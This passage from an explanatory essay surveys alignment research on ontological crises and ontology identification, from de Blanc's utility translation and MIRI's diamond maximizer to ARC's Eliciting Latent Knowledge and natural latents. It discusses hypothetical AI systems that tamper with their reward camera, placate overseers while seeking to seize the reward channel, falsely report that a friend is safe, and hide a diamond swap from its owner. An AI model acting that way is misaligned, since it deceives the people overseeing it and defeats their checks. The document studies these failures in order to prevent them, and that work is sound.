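This does not harm de Blanc's goal, which concerns only the right end. Whether it harms the second goal is less clear. The translated utilities rise by 1, then by a half, a half and 1, so the agent would rather stand on square 2 for certain than take an even chance of square 1 or square 3. If the new squares were evenly spaced in value, the agent would be indifferent between the two options. The original goal does not determine which attitude to risk is right, because the old corridor had no such squares to choose between.

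### Where the procedure goes wrong

The search found several local optima, but two maps can also tie for the best possible score, which is zero. Suppose an agent believes there are two rooms that look alike, and its only action takes it to the other room. It values being in room A. It then adopts a new model with the same structure. One map matches A with A and B with B, and another swaps them. Both reproduce every prediction and score zero, but under the second the agent wants to be in room B. An agent that remembered which room it started in could tell the two maps apart, but the score doesn't use the agent's beliefs about where it is, and de Blanc's first requirement forbids using the labels.

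More information about the world doesn't always settle such a tie. One example in the discussion of *Go west, young man!*, a post about preferences that people express in terms of imperfect maps, is a person instructed to travel west. On a better map, this could mean covering as much westward distance as possible, in which case a westward-orbiting space station would be ideal. It could also mean reaching the most westerly longitude, which depends on where the mapmaker cuts the globe, or finding a pot of gold a few miles west. One commenter points out that choosing between these requires knowing why somebody gave the instruction.

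A different difficulty arises when the thing the agent values doesn't exist. Suppose the old model has an empty room 1 and a room 2 that contains gold, and the agent's sensor shows a glitter exactly when gold is present. The agent can stay where it is or switch rooms. It then learns that both rooms are empty. If the sensor never shows a glitter in the new model, no new state can reproduce what the old model predicts for room 2. The score is then infinite for every pair of maps, so the procedure can't pick a best one.

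Now suppose that the sensor in room 2 shows a glitter by mistake 1% of the time. The score becomes finite, and the best maps match each room with the room of the same number, except that new room 2 counts as the old room with gold only with some probability $d$. Four of the comparisons between state predictions each contribute $-\ln d$, and one comparison between observations also depends on $d$. Together they come to

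$$-4.01\ln d-0.99\ln(1-d)$$

plus a constant. This is smallest at $d = 4.01/5$, or about 0.80. If gold was worth 1, the translated utility is 0 for room 1 and 0.80 for room 2, so the agent goes and stands in an empty room. The map is a sensible answer to the question of which room is which. It is a bad answer to the question of where the gold is, and the calculation gives no warning that there isn't any.

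Matching states by their predictions can also treat different states as the same. Suppose an agent wants a person to be happy, and its old model has a happy state and a sad one. A better model adds a state in which the person only pretends to be happy. If the pretence produces the same observations as happiness and responds to the agent's actions in the same way, $\phi$ maps both to the old happy state, so they get the same utility. Most people who want their friends to be happy would reject that translation.

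Arbital's article *Rescuing the utility function* describes a case in which the latest version of a goal is the wrong thing to translate. People who value warmth for its own sake come to believe that heat is a fluid called caloric, decide that the fluid is what they value, and then learn that it doesn't exist. The nearest real thing to caloric might be electricity. The article suggests that they go back to their original feelings about warmth and attach those to the motion of particles. De Blanc's procedure might get this case right by luck, since heat flows from hot things to cold ones under either theory. But it starts from a finished utility function, with no record of how anybody arrived at it, so it can't go back to an earlier one.

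### Close and correct translations

De Blanc's score is exact, so anyone with two maps can calculate which does better. In that sense he has stated the problem formally, but he gives no criterion for when a translation is correct rather than close. The score measures how well the maps preserve predictions, and the examples with the gold and the pretence show that a map can preserve them as well as possible and still lose what the goal was about.

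De Blanc judged the answer in the corridor example by intuition. He thought the agent should stand at the right end, or perhaps, "stretching plausibility a bit", one step short of it because the corridor is longer than expected. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, observes that writers on the subject usually choose examples where it is moderately obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. Such examples help catch a bad procedure, but a designer most needs a procedure for cases where no answer is obvious.

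Readers raised some of these doubts straight away in a LessWrong discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, which began in May 2011. One commenter thought that changing ontologies involved so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetrical. The asymmetry matters less than the commenter feared, because de Blanc always treats a model's own predictions as the true ones and compares the models in both directions. But he doesn't explain why the divergence is the right measure, and using it makes the score infinite when the gold disappears.

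*What's a good ontology?* (2015) calls de Blanc's paper a "preliminary attempt" and instead has the agent treat a change of ontology as one more action. The agent uses its current ontology to predict the change's effects and its current values to judge them. This could stop an agent from adopting concepts that would ruin its goals. It is less helpful when the agent already has good evidence against its current ontology, because the prediction would come from the model it is about to give up.

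De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said that it would take too much computation for large ontologies. He left open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors change. He also suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when they learn that the world is not as they thought. Theorems on translating between models came only in later work.

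### Whether people have a method to copy

Wei Dai took up that suggestion in 2012 and doubted there was much to find. *Ontological crisis in humans* begins with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model contains everyday objects, and its utility function takes a list of them as input. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, and the program crashes because the utility function can't process the new inputs.

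Dai argues that people are in a position similar to the robot's before the prank. Our everyday models treat the self, other people and inanimate matter as basic, and our values seem to apply to those things. We treat pain as if it were a label attached to a person, though physics contains no such label. When we learn physics, we keep the old model instead of rewriting our values in terms of particles, and we add rules for consulting physics in the few situations where it improves our predictions.

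He calls this "rather clever", since nobody then has to decide which patterns of particles are pain. But he doubts it would still work in a future where people can make vast numbers of copies of themselves or merge into group minds. He also considers that there may be no acceptable translation. Many people dislike arbitrary moral choices and would want a principled method, but our models evolved haphazardly, and there may be no principled way to translate values that depend on them.

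Several of Dai's commenters saw no crisis. One said that learning that apples are made of atoms didn't make them any harder to eat. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests this might be true in general because our values are not about the lowest level of description, so they can survive even radical changes in what we believe about it. That works for apples because the new physics doesn't change what we mean by an apple, but it doesn't help when the everyday concept itself no longer clearly applies. For example, another commenter asked how someone who wants everybody's views to count equally should treat a person who makes a huge number of copies of themselves.

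Another reply was that our values already refer to the world and need no translation, because the world produces our everyday models and those models produce our judgments. This explains well what a person's values imply in situations their brain can represent. But De Blanc's agent needs a utility for every state of its new model, including states with no brain to make the judgment.

Commenters also disagreed about what kind of problem it is. One thought there were too many acceptable translations rather than none. If the only requirement is that the robot still collects change in the house it was built for, many utility functions over particles meet it. This is the more natural reading of the two identical rooms, though it does little to reassure anyone who, like the people Dai had in mind, objects to an arbitrary choice.

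The best evidence that people have a method would be a case in which they used it. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their preferences. Dai thought this was a mild case at most, because taking God out of the model leaves the self, other people and matter as they were. A commenter replied that it was the harder kind, because something that turns out to be made of parts still exists and can be traced to them, while something that was never there can't. The example of the missing gold supports the commenter. According to Arbital, someone who had believed that goodness is whatever God wants could despair, look for the nearest thing to God, or return to the moral feelings they had before they adopted that theory. Arbital recommends the last but concedes that each response is consistent once adopted, so a person can't choose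 between them on grounds of consistency.

*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) is more optimistic, and says that humans get through such crises "amazingly well". It credits our loose sense of self and our imperfect utility functions, and suggests that AI researchers should learn from them. Most people do carry on after a change of worldview, but they might cope just as well if their values had changed into something they would once have rejected. One of Dai's commenters illustrated this difficulty with free will. When people learn that they are physical systems, some deny it, some revise what they mean by free will, and some conclude that it doesn't exist. The commenter asked which of these outcomes counts as success.

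## Ontology identification: the diamond example

De Blanc's procedure needs two models whose states we can list. In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein wanted to score an agent on its goal even when the model is an arbitrary program. They and Yudkowsky studied this problem using the seemingly exact goal of making as much diamond as possible.

### Why observations are not enough

If a goal concerned only what the agent observes, nobody would have to look inside the agent's model. Soares rejects defining goals this way, using the example of an agent that receives a video stream and gets a positive reward only when the video shows smiling human faces. An agent that scored well on the Legg-Hutter measure might put a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and make sure it stayed there.

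A reward that depends only on the video must be the same in any two worlds that produce the same video, so if a photograph and a crowd look alike to the camera, the reward cannot favor the crowd. A better camera makes faking harder, but Soares points out that the agent will pursue the real goal only if that is the easiest way to get the reward. People could penalize tampering whenever they noticed it, but he expects that a capable agent would then placate them while it looked for a way to take over the reward channel permanently.

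A person's observations are no better as a standard. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can leave the friend somewhere dangerous and use the resources it saves to improve the operator's life. In both cases it reports that the friend is safe, and the operator believes it. Abandoning the friend is the better outcome judged by what the operator sees, but most people would reject it if they knew the truth. The score therefore has to depend on what actually happens.

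### A goal that looks exact

Soares scores an agent by counting the carbon atoms that are covalently bound to four other carbon atoms (joined to them by shared electrons) and adding up the count over time. In the notation of the Legg-Hutter measure, one could write this as

$$D(A)=\sum_{M\in T}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,d(M,A)$$

where $d(M,A)$ is the total amount of diamond when agent $A$ acts in environment $M$. Soares doesn't give this formula, but it shows what is missing. Computing $d$ would take a procedure that accepts any program, along with its history of actions and observations, and returns a number of atoms. Nobody has such a procedure, so $d$ is in the same position as the Greek letter in the philosopher's paper on chess.

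In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks for a program that, if run on an impossibly large computer, would make about as much diamond as is physically possible. He chose diamond to keep human values out of the problem. If nobody can solve even this version, the complexity of human values can't be the only obstacle to giving machines good goals.

An agent with unlimited computing power would not need shortcuts, but if it ran on a physical computer, it would still have to avoid dropping an anvil on itself, build trustworthy successors, and deal with other agents that can predict it. Yudkowsky therefore describes a simpler version, the unreflective diamond maximizer, which runs on a Cartesian computer and faces no other agents like itself. He thinks ontology identification is plausibly the main difficulty that remains. A commenter on the *diamond maximizer* article suggested a different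 simplification, a world full of computers with reflective oracles, which would keep the problem of self-reference.

Yudkowsky's main Arbital article on the subject, *Ontology identification problem*, distinguishes two reasons why a programmer might fail to write the formula for diamond. The programmer may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, since carbon contains protons, protons contain quarks, and quarks may contain something else. Or the programmer may know exactly what diamond is but be unable to find it in the agent's model. The tutorial *ontology identification* calls the first case an unknown territory and the second an unknown map.

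Yudkowsky gives an extreme example of an unknown map. Suppose a program predicts the output of an agent's camera very well. Programmers know what the program's output means, but not what anything inside it means. It might simulate a large universe, find an advanced civilization there, and use that civilization to predict the camera's next bits. To learn how much diamond our own world contains, a formula would have to decode the simulation, find the civilization, and decode its thoughts. Even then, it would get the answer only if the civilization had already worked it out.

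Soares considers a more ordinary case, a program that computes quantum physics. He finds it plausible that any accurate, detailed model of our world has a part that roughly corresponds to atoms, just as an atomic model has a part that corresponds to water. But the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases, and the physics may be something nobody expected.

### An agent that believes only in atoms

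Fixing the kind of model in advance can make diamond easy to find. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build an agent called AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all simulations of universes made of atoms. Each atom is an entry with a number for its type, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bound to. The agent measures diamond by counting the type-6 entries bound to exactly four other type-6 entries. The programmers also give it a rule for turning simulated light into camera data, which avoids most of the problem of naturalized induction.

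The real world is quantum-mechanical, so none of these hypotheses describes it directly. After enough experiments, the simplest hypothesis that still fits is that the agent lives in a universe of classical atoms, where an enormous computer simulates quantum physics and controls what the camera shows. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation. Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious what the agent would do.

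Letting the agent consider quantum worlds doesn't help if its formula still counts entries of type 6. It finds none in a quantum world and returns zero. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Score for manufacturing diamond | Score for trying to influence an outer universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum world | 0.999999 | 0 | 0 |
| Atomic universe with a computer that simulates a quantum world | 0.000001 | 0 | 5 |
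| Expected score | | 0 | 0.000005 |

The agent tries to influence the outer universe, although it is almost certain that there isn't one. If the formula returned some other constant for quantum worlds, it would add the same amount to both plans' scores and leave the agent's choice unchanged. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent that gives all quantum worlds the same score behaves exactly as if it gave them zero probability.

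Programmers today could use quantum fields instead of atoms, but Yudkowsky, like Soares, thinks a design should not assume that current physics is final. When a design would fail catastrophically if that assumption were false, he wants its programmers to at least mark the assumption prominently.

### Recognizers, labels and causes

Programmers could let the agent choose its own models and write a tool that finds atoms in the current one. Soares expects this to fail when the agent switches to a nuclear model, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool might find no carbon, and the agent would then be indifferent between all outcomes in its leading hypothesis. The tiny probabilities it still assigns to other hypotheses would determine its actions, as in the table.

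The tool could break long before the agent discovers new physics. In *ontology identification*, programmers show the agent's camera some graphite, buckytubes (tiny tubes of carbon) and a diamond, and watch which parts of the agent's model respond. They find the concept of carbon but lose it when the agent reorganizes its model to save computing time. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong described gains in capability as changes to an agent's world-model. He expected things to go "hideously wrong" if the model changed while the goals kept their original, naive definitions.

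Yudkowsky's Arbital article suggests requiring every hypothesis to be in a language whose terms the goal can refer to, such as dynamic Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of what causes what from one moment to the next. Such a language could still account for any computable sequence of observations. He hopes that in a rich enough language, the best hypothesis would already include diamond as a category, perhaps number 803,844 on a list. He expects this to fail if the language can naturally describe the environment only by simulating another program. The goal could then refer to parts of the simulator's description, but the diamond would be as hard to find as before.

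Even with a readable model, the goal has to pick out the right category. A program could search for objects made of six electrons, six protons and six neutrons that each share electrons with four others of the same kind. It could repeat the search whenever the model changed, provided the programmers had guessed correctly how the model would represent carbon. But about one carbon atom in 90 has a seventh neutron, so the search would wrongly exclude that atom and its four neighbors, roughly 5% of the atoms in a natural diamond. Yudkowsky's definition in the *diamond maximizer* article allows any number of neutrons.

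Another option is to show the agent labelled pictures and define diamond as whatever causes the pictures labelled "diamond". But the cause could be the light reflected from the stone, the stone itself, the geological pressure that formed it, or the laws of physics. *Ontology identification* suggests that several well-chosen sets of pictures might settle this. It leaves open which sets would pick out diamond and no other white sparkly thing, even for an agent trying to maximize the result. Yudkowsky also mentions a problem he credits to Christiano. A distant superintelligence could decide to simulate many copies of the agent, and the most probable cause of the agent's pictures would then be whatever that superintelligence wanted.

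Labelled pictures have an advantage over a hand-coded tool because they don't depend on the agent's first model. Soares suggests that whenever the agent finds a better model, it could use the labelled data to work out again what the labels refer to. He calls this promising but says that formalizing it will require new ideas.

If several identifications fit, Yudkowsky would have the agent ask its programmers instead of pursuing a mixture of them all. But the agent also has to identify the programmers, and it may fail for the same reason it failed to find carbon. That would be worse than losing the diamond, because asking the programmers is how the agent corrects its mistakes. A commenter on Arbital replied that the agent could find its programmers again in whatever way it first learned what a programmer was. This is a good answer only if the agent learned the term from experience instead of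 relying on a hand-written definition.

Yudkowsky thinks designers might avoid the problem in practice by building a limited system with fixed algorithms and a known representation. He also outlines a small research problem in which an agent learns a simple causal network from its observations and has a goal about the cause of the cause of what it sees. The task is to write a program that finds this object in whatever network the agent learns. Later versions would add new evidence that changes the network. This problem is closer to a formal statement than the diamond example because whoever builds the environment knows the correct object.

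### Rescuing the utility function

Intuitively, an agent that learns about nuclei should decide that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons and go on making diamond. In the Arbital article on "rescuing" a utility function, Yudkowsky defends the general principle that if X turns out to consist of Y, one should by default feel about Y as one felt about X. He compares this to the rule that a new scientific theory must still predict familiar observations, as when astronomers who put the sun at the center still had to explain why it appears to rise.

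Yudkowsky's main example is a person who values warmth and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Imagining particles doesn't make the person feel warm, so they may conclude that the universe contains no real warmth. Yudkowsky replies that human emotions respond to a built-in picture of the world, which we shouldn't expect physics to match. The moving particles are the warmth, so warm water is still warm. He thinks a person who despairs because there is "really no such thing as heat" is mistaking a value judgment, that only the basic ingredients of the universe can matter, for a discovery.

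He suggests imagining that one had grown up knowing the truth and had never heard anyone call it upsetting. Someone raised that way would probably value heat as the motion of particles without hesitation. The answer is less clear if people had always valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. They might go on valuing both, or they might feel differently about one of them after learning that the two are physically different.

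This advice is for people, who can consult their feelings about a proposed match. For an agent, it leaves out the hardest step, which is working out that X consists of Y so that X's value can be transferred to Y. Yudkowsky calls the agent's version of this problem the utility rebinding problem and says on Arbital that nobody has a candidate formula for it. That is slightly overstated, because de Blanc published one in 2011, although an agent using it could end up standing in an empty room.

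### Was "diamond" ever exact?

The case for treating this as a mathematical problem is that AIXI-atomic's failure doesn't depend on borderline cases. Programmers could choose whether to count carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than the more common carbon-12, as carbon. Either way, a successful agent would turn most of what it could reach into diamond, while AIXI-atomic might never make any. People also largely agree about what AIXI-atomic should have done when it learned about nuclei, which suggests that there is a rule to find. Yudkowsky proposes looking for it by asking how an agent should redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only kind. Researchers could work separately on how an agent should detect edge cases and ask about them.

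However, the definition is exact only in a description of the world where every atom is either bound to another or not. The *diamond maximizer* article leaves the reader to define "bound" and to decide how to count a quantum system only partly in a bound state. The definition also covers more than diamond. A molecule of the gas neopentane has a carbon atom at its center bound to four others, so every molecule counts as a little diamond. Lonsdaleite, a rare form of carbon with a different crystal structure, counts as fully as diamond does, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

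Yudkowsky compares carbon-14 to a chimpanzee. People who value persons learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have only some of them. They then have to decide how much chimpanzees matter, which biological facts alone can't settle. He accepts that rebinding a goal similarly involves settling questions of value. This is awkward because he chose the diamond example to keep values out. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle about where a system would get information about people's values if it learns only from their answers to objective questions, but needs to understand their values to identify the right concept.

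*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that "ontology identification" covers many different problems, which vary in difficulty and need different methods. One large group concerns granularity, the level of detail in a model. The move from atoms to nuclei seems to belong there, while a program whose model of the world is hidden inside a simulated civilization poses a different kind of problem.

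A commenter on Yudkowsky's Arbital article called the problem "an artifact of the toy example". The commenter argued that diamond is so simple that it tempts people to write down a model of the world and point to the diamond in it, an approach the commenter considered a dead end for real goals and almost as clearly for diamond. The commenter agreed that it is hard to get agents to care about the real world, but thought this was a strange way to describe the difficulty. The commenter added that MIRI's researchers had a subtler justification when pressed, but that it didn't seem to have been published.

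The argument from common agreement is strong for our own world, where the definition causes trouble only in borderline cases. It is much weaker for a formula like $D(A)$, which adds up scores over every program, because many programs describe universes with no protons, electrons or bonds, and people have no shared opinion about how much diamond those contain. Scoring all of these universes zero seems reasonable, but it requires knowing which programs describe them, and AIXI-atomic shows what happens when the wrong worlds are scored zero. The diamond example separates the problem of matching goals to models from MIRI's other problems, but it provides no equivalent of the next bit in Solomonoff's game, which lets anyone check whether a prediction was right.

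### Value learning and multi-level models

MIRI used the diamond-making machine only as an example. In the agenda's section on values, Soares and Fallenstein hoped that agents could learn human goals from labelled examples, as programs learn to recognize cats. They considered attaching the labels to parts of the agent's world-model, but these labels may stop working if the model's ontology changes. They also considered attaching the labels to observations, but the agent would then have to learn which objects in its model the labels refer to. Ontology identification is therefore a problem either way.

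They thought a solution would probably require multi-level world-models, which describe the same things at several levels of detail. An agent with such a model would think about wings when designing an airplane and atoms when doing chemistry, and it would know that wings consist of atoms. Programmers could attach the goal to a high-level concept, such as "that hard sparkly stuff". When the agent discovered nuclei, it would revise the links to the lower levels, and the goal might stay attached to the same concept. But Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with such models, even with infinite computing power. He suggested starting with two levels and leaving the lower one only partly filled in.

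The agenda lists building multi-level world-models from sense data "in a manner amenable to ontology identification" as a separate technical problem. But one of the open questions in ontology identification is which types of world-model are amenable to it. Because that problem had not yet been stated formally, a researcher who had built a multi-level model had no test for whether it was the right kind.

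The same gap affects the agenda's plan for agents that learn by modelling their operators. Soares describes a system that at first models its operator as a simple reward function and later as a changeable creature made of cells, atoms and quantum fields. Its method for inferring the operator's preferences has to keep working as the model changes, so it has to identify a person in the new model, which is harder than identifying a diamond.

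## Eliciting latent knowledge and natural latents: later restatements of ontology identification

Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer needed a way to find diamond in any program, and nobody knew how to check whether a procedure had found it. Later researchers asked narrower questions. In 2021 Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asked how to train a model to truthfully answer plain questions about things its cameras don't show. John Wentworth and David Lorell asked which concepts in one model must have a counterpart in every other model that makes the same predictions.

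### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner can't operate it, so an AI system does. The main part of this system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People rate some of the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video should get a high rating.

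This search could settle on a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or one that makes the camera show a picture of the diamond. Soares had described the same failure in his example of a photograph of smiling faces. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap or the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training the predictor to report it.

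Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on extra cameras, partly because they would rather not build a system that constantly searches for ways to fool its owner. If the owner could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", they could reject a bad plan without understanding how it works.

### A translator and a simulator

The designers add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them. They can train it on scenes that people can judge with confidence, such as ones where a weak AI operates the vault, so any tampering would be obvious. They hope that a reporter that answers correctly in these scenes will also do so when people can't tell what happened.

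Christiano and colleagues test this hope on a simplified case in which the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of dependencies between variables that lets one calculate probabilities for some variables from the values of others. Yudkowsky had considered similar diagrams as a language for hypotheses. The person's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point.

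The designers want a reporter called the direct translator, which searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to the matching value. De Blanc's map from new states to old ones had the same purpose. But training might instead produce a human simulator, which takes only the actions and videos from the predictor and computes what a person would conclude from them.

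| Scene | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it off in full view | No | No |
| A robber swaps it for a perfect fake | No | Yes |

The training scenes are like the top two rows, so both reporters give the same answers in training and get the same score. If the people who label the scenes make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

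### The builder and the breaker

ARC looks for a better method by playing a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a scenario in which it could produce a bad reporter. The builder can look for inconsistencies in the scenario. If there aren't any, the builder has to propose a different strategy.

The breaker's situation doesn't have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues worry that a method that works for human-level AI systems could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They also find simple imagined cases much faster to study than real networks.

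To win, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and has the information to answer correctly. Borderline cases such as carbon-14 don't count. With this test, researchers can recognize a bad translation even when it preserves every prediction, which they could not do with de Blanc's score. For example, the reporter fails if it answers that the diamond is on the pedestal when the diamond is in a robber's bag.

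ARC kept the agenda's question of how to find a goal's objects in a model, but dropped the demand for a score in every possible universe. The question still has no formal statement. People have to judge what a model "understands" or "knows", and a strategy passes only because nobody has thought of a way to break it. The traders in logical induction play much the same role as the breaker, but Garrabrant and colleagues defined which traders are permitted and proved that none of them could succeed. Christiano and colleagues usually leave their counterexamples informal, expecting that they could make them more precise if asked.

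In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the scene wrong, so training penalizes it. The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates an observer careful enough to check all hundred. This reporter does as well in training as the translator, but it will miss an attack that exploits a property of transistors no human knows about.

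The builder then adds AI assistants that do science and teach people what they find. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are safe and work well. The breaker objects that this approach may take too much computation, since ARC wants a method that adds only slightly to the computation needed to train the predictor. Some knowledge may take far less computation to acquire by training a network on data than by any process that ends with a person understanding it. For example, a future program that predicts how proteins fold could take much less computation to train than one that also explains why they fold that way.

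The builder's next idea is to search directly for the changes to a person's own Bayes net that would most improve the person's predictions. With luck, a person who used the new net could predict as well as the predictor. But the best net might have no variables for diamonds or robbers. The person could then predict the video very well without knowing how to answer questions about anything else.

### Where ontology identification comes in

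Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the special case of ELK in which the AI does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. They link to de Blanc's paper and Soares's 2015 report as earlier accounts of similar problems. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes learning to map between an AI's model and a person's as the core difficulty.

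"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes ontology mismatch differently from Yudkowsky. It says it can help to imagine people who think in terms of solid objects and an AI that thinks in terms of atoms, but it considers a mismatch in basic physics unlikely. An AI might instead make long-range predictions from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what individual people want. The most worrying case it describes is a messy model whose parts a person wouldn't recognize as concepts.

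They compare the person's task to receiving the code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it, along with a program that turns the simulation into video. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover the rules on their own. Given the code, they might need only a few years to work out which parts of it correspond to everyday things, and the right match could be obvious once they saw it.

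Christiano and colleagues weren't satisfied with that hope. They wanted to describe how people could recognize the right match for any Bayes net, even if nobody would have time to carry out the procedure. This is very close to the unbounded solution MIRI wanted, and they didn't have one either. They were also unsure how much such a solution would achieve, since a real network may contain learned procedures with goals of their own. They couldn't tell whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

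### Penalties for the simulator

If the reporters give the same answers in training, designers could try to distinguish them by how they work. A direct translator needs only a dictionary, while a human simulator needs a whole model of a person, so a penalty for complexity might favor the translator. But the dictionary can grow without any obvious limit as the predictor gets larger and stranger, and may eventually become more complex than the simulator, whose complexity depends only on the person. A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* likewise noted that a strong preference for simplicity could rule out the translator.

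A penalty for slow reporters has a similar weakness, but Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about it because the translator can reuse the predictor's calculations, while the simulator has to work through the scene again as a person would.

They also consider penalizing a reporter for reading things that the predictor works out late. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which comes last, while the translator needs only the facts about the diamond. The breaker imagines a robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering happens, it is clear that the owner won't believe there was a theft, but not yet whether there will be one. A reporter that reads only far enough to predict what the owner will believe can therefore answer sooner than the translator.

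### What became of the problem at ARC

In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues expected significant progress within a year, towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem was hard. Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for new strategies. Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, stated that the problem was unsolved in the worst case. In the online discussion of the same title, one participant suggested forcing the AI's ontology to stay compatible with people's, but ARC thought its existing counterexamples were meant to cover this.

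The first round brought 30 proposals from 25 people, and eight of them shared $70,000, according to the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC received 197 proposals in all. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, totaling $274,000. ARC planned to publish summaries of the proposals and counterexamples to them, so a proposal could evidently win money without solving the problem.

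The Alignment Research Center then reframed the question so that nobody would have to translate the predictor's concepts. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes collecting scenes in which the diamond really stays in the vault, explaining why the predictor's calculations make it appear on camera, and checking whether the same explanation applies to each new scene. Normally, the image is steady because light reflects from a steady arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the image is steady because the robber copied the stone's appearance, so the normal explanation no longer applies even though the video looks the same.

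The article proposes several small test problems, including one in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton like Orseau and Ring's. Two sensors are 50 rows and 50 columns apart. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so one that passes over the first sensor can reach the second 200 steps later. Two separate gliders could produce the same readings by coincidence. The task is to tell these cases apart by examining the inside of a model that predicts the readings. Whoever runs the grid knows the right answer, as in the small problem about causal networks that Yudkowsky outlined.

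The plan depends on a definition of "explanation", and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no adequate one. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the researcher Michael Winer, speaking for himself, lists this kind of anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda. He writes that nobody has turned it into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture" and that it is mostly set aside for now.

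ARC now works mainly on estimating how a network behaves from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Winer explains how this differs from sampling with a problem about prime factors. Each number up to $2^{30}$ has the value 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value. If 100 numbers are checked and their values add up to 10, sampling gives an estimate of 0.1, because it treats the other numbers as similar to those 100. ARC's kind of estimate starts by assuming that the values average zero and are unrelated to each other. The 100 checked values then give no information about the rest, so the estimate is $10/2^{30}$, or about one hundred-millionth. This caution matters for a model that might behave well on every tested input and badly on others.

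*ARC's research agenda* (2026), an outside critique, identifies the agenda's key problem as catastrophic failures too rare to show up in testing. Researchers can check progress on estimation by comparing errors and computing time, and the Alignment Research Center has launched another contest, for estimating the behavior of random networks. But the center has struggled to state the general principle. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) presents a first attempt but warns that it "does not quite make sense".

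Even with a perfect method for estimating how often a model does something terrible, one would still have to define "terrible". Winer wants a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, and he calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. If the function has to score states of the world, ARC will need the same kind of formula that Yudkowsky couldn't write for diamond.

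In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano explains why he came back as executive director. He is betting that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding explanations for neural networks is feasible, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still believes explanations would help designers define a training objective by what causes a pattern in the data, such as a diamond that keeps appearing on camera. But ARC hasn't spent much time on this idea recently, because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

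### Concepts that every model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, set aside the inner workings of any particular model and consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but explain them differently. A latent is a variable in an agent's model that the agent doesn't observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

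Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide what they observe into at least two pieces, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if

$$P[X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda]=P[X_1\mid\Lambda]\,P[X_2\mid\Lambda]\quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

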